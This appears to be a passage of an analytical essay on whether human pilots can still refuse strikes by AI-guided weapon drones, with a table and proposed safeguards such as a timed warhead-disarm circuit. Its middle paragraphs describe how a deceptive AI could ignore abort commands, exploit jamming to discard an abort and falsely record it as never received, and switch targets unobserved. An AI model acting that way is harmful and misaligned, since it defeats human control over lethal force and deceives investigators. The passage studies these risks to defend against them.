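A commander can prevent every wrongful strike only by leaving the weapons battery off. A commander who switches it on has accepted in advance that some strikes will probably be wrong, and can't object when one happens.

### What the operator can still refuse

| Condition | If the machine is honestly mistaken | If an AI system wants the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A view of the target until lock-on, often a coarse one | The system could mark the wrong object or switch targets later |
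| Time | Seconds after lock-on, and none once the link fails | The system could cut off the operator early |
| Authority | The pilot can decline to lock on, but an abort needs a working link | The system could ignore the abort |
| Independence | A second drone may reveal the mistake but can't stop the weapon | Only limits outside the system's control still help |
| Variety | Usually one pilot, though others may watch | The system could use a drone that needs no pilot |

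If the machine is mistaken rather than deceptive, the pilot of a drone that locks on to one chosen object can genuinely refuse the strike before lock-on, provided the mistake is visible by then. After lock-on, the pilot can occasionally react to something sudden, such as a child running into the camera's view. Once the drone loses its link to the pilot, nobody can refuse. If a weapon searches for its own target while out of contact, nobody can refuse a particular strike at any stage, and the person who launches it can refuse only the whole mission.

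Jamming would help an AI that was seeking control. If its software decides when to treat the link as lost, the AI could discard an abort command and record that it never arrived. That record would look ordinary to investigators in a war with thousands of lost links. The AI could also change targets after the link failed, when no one was watching, and the explosion would destroy much of the evidence.

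The 2023 directive lists cyber attacks, spoofing and infiltration of the industrial supply chain among the possible causes of failure (Human Rights Watch, 2023). But its protections against tampering are aimed at "unauthorized parties", and an AI system that an armed force had itself installed might be fully authorised.

The limited software on today's drones gives some protection against deception, because a program that follows a patch of pixels has no aims and could not plan to deceive anyone. The danger would come from a more capable system elsewhere that assigns the targets, supplies the map or writes the software updates. Such a system could mislead the pilot before lock-on without touching the drone, so the pilot would need a separate view of the target, as the pilot of a larger drone would.

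Engineers could also have the separate circuit that waits for a pilot's signed command arm the warhead at lock-on and disarm it after 20 seconds. That would stop a drone from searching for other targets for the rest of its battery life, and it would work without a link once the pilot had sent the command. But at 28 metres per second, a drone covers 560 metres in 20 seconds, which in a town is far enough to reach many people the pilot never chose.
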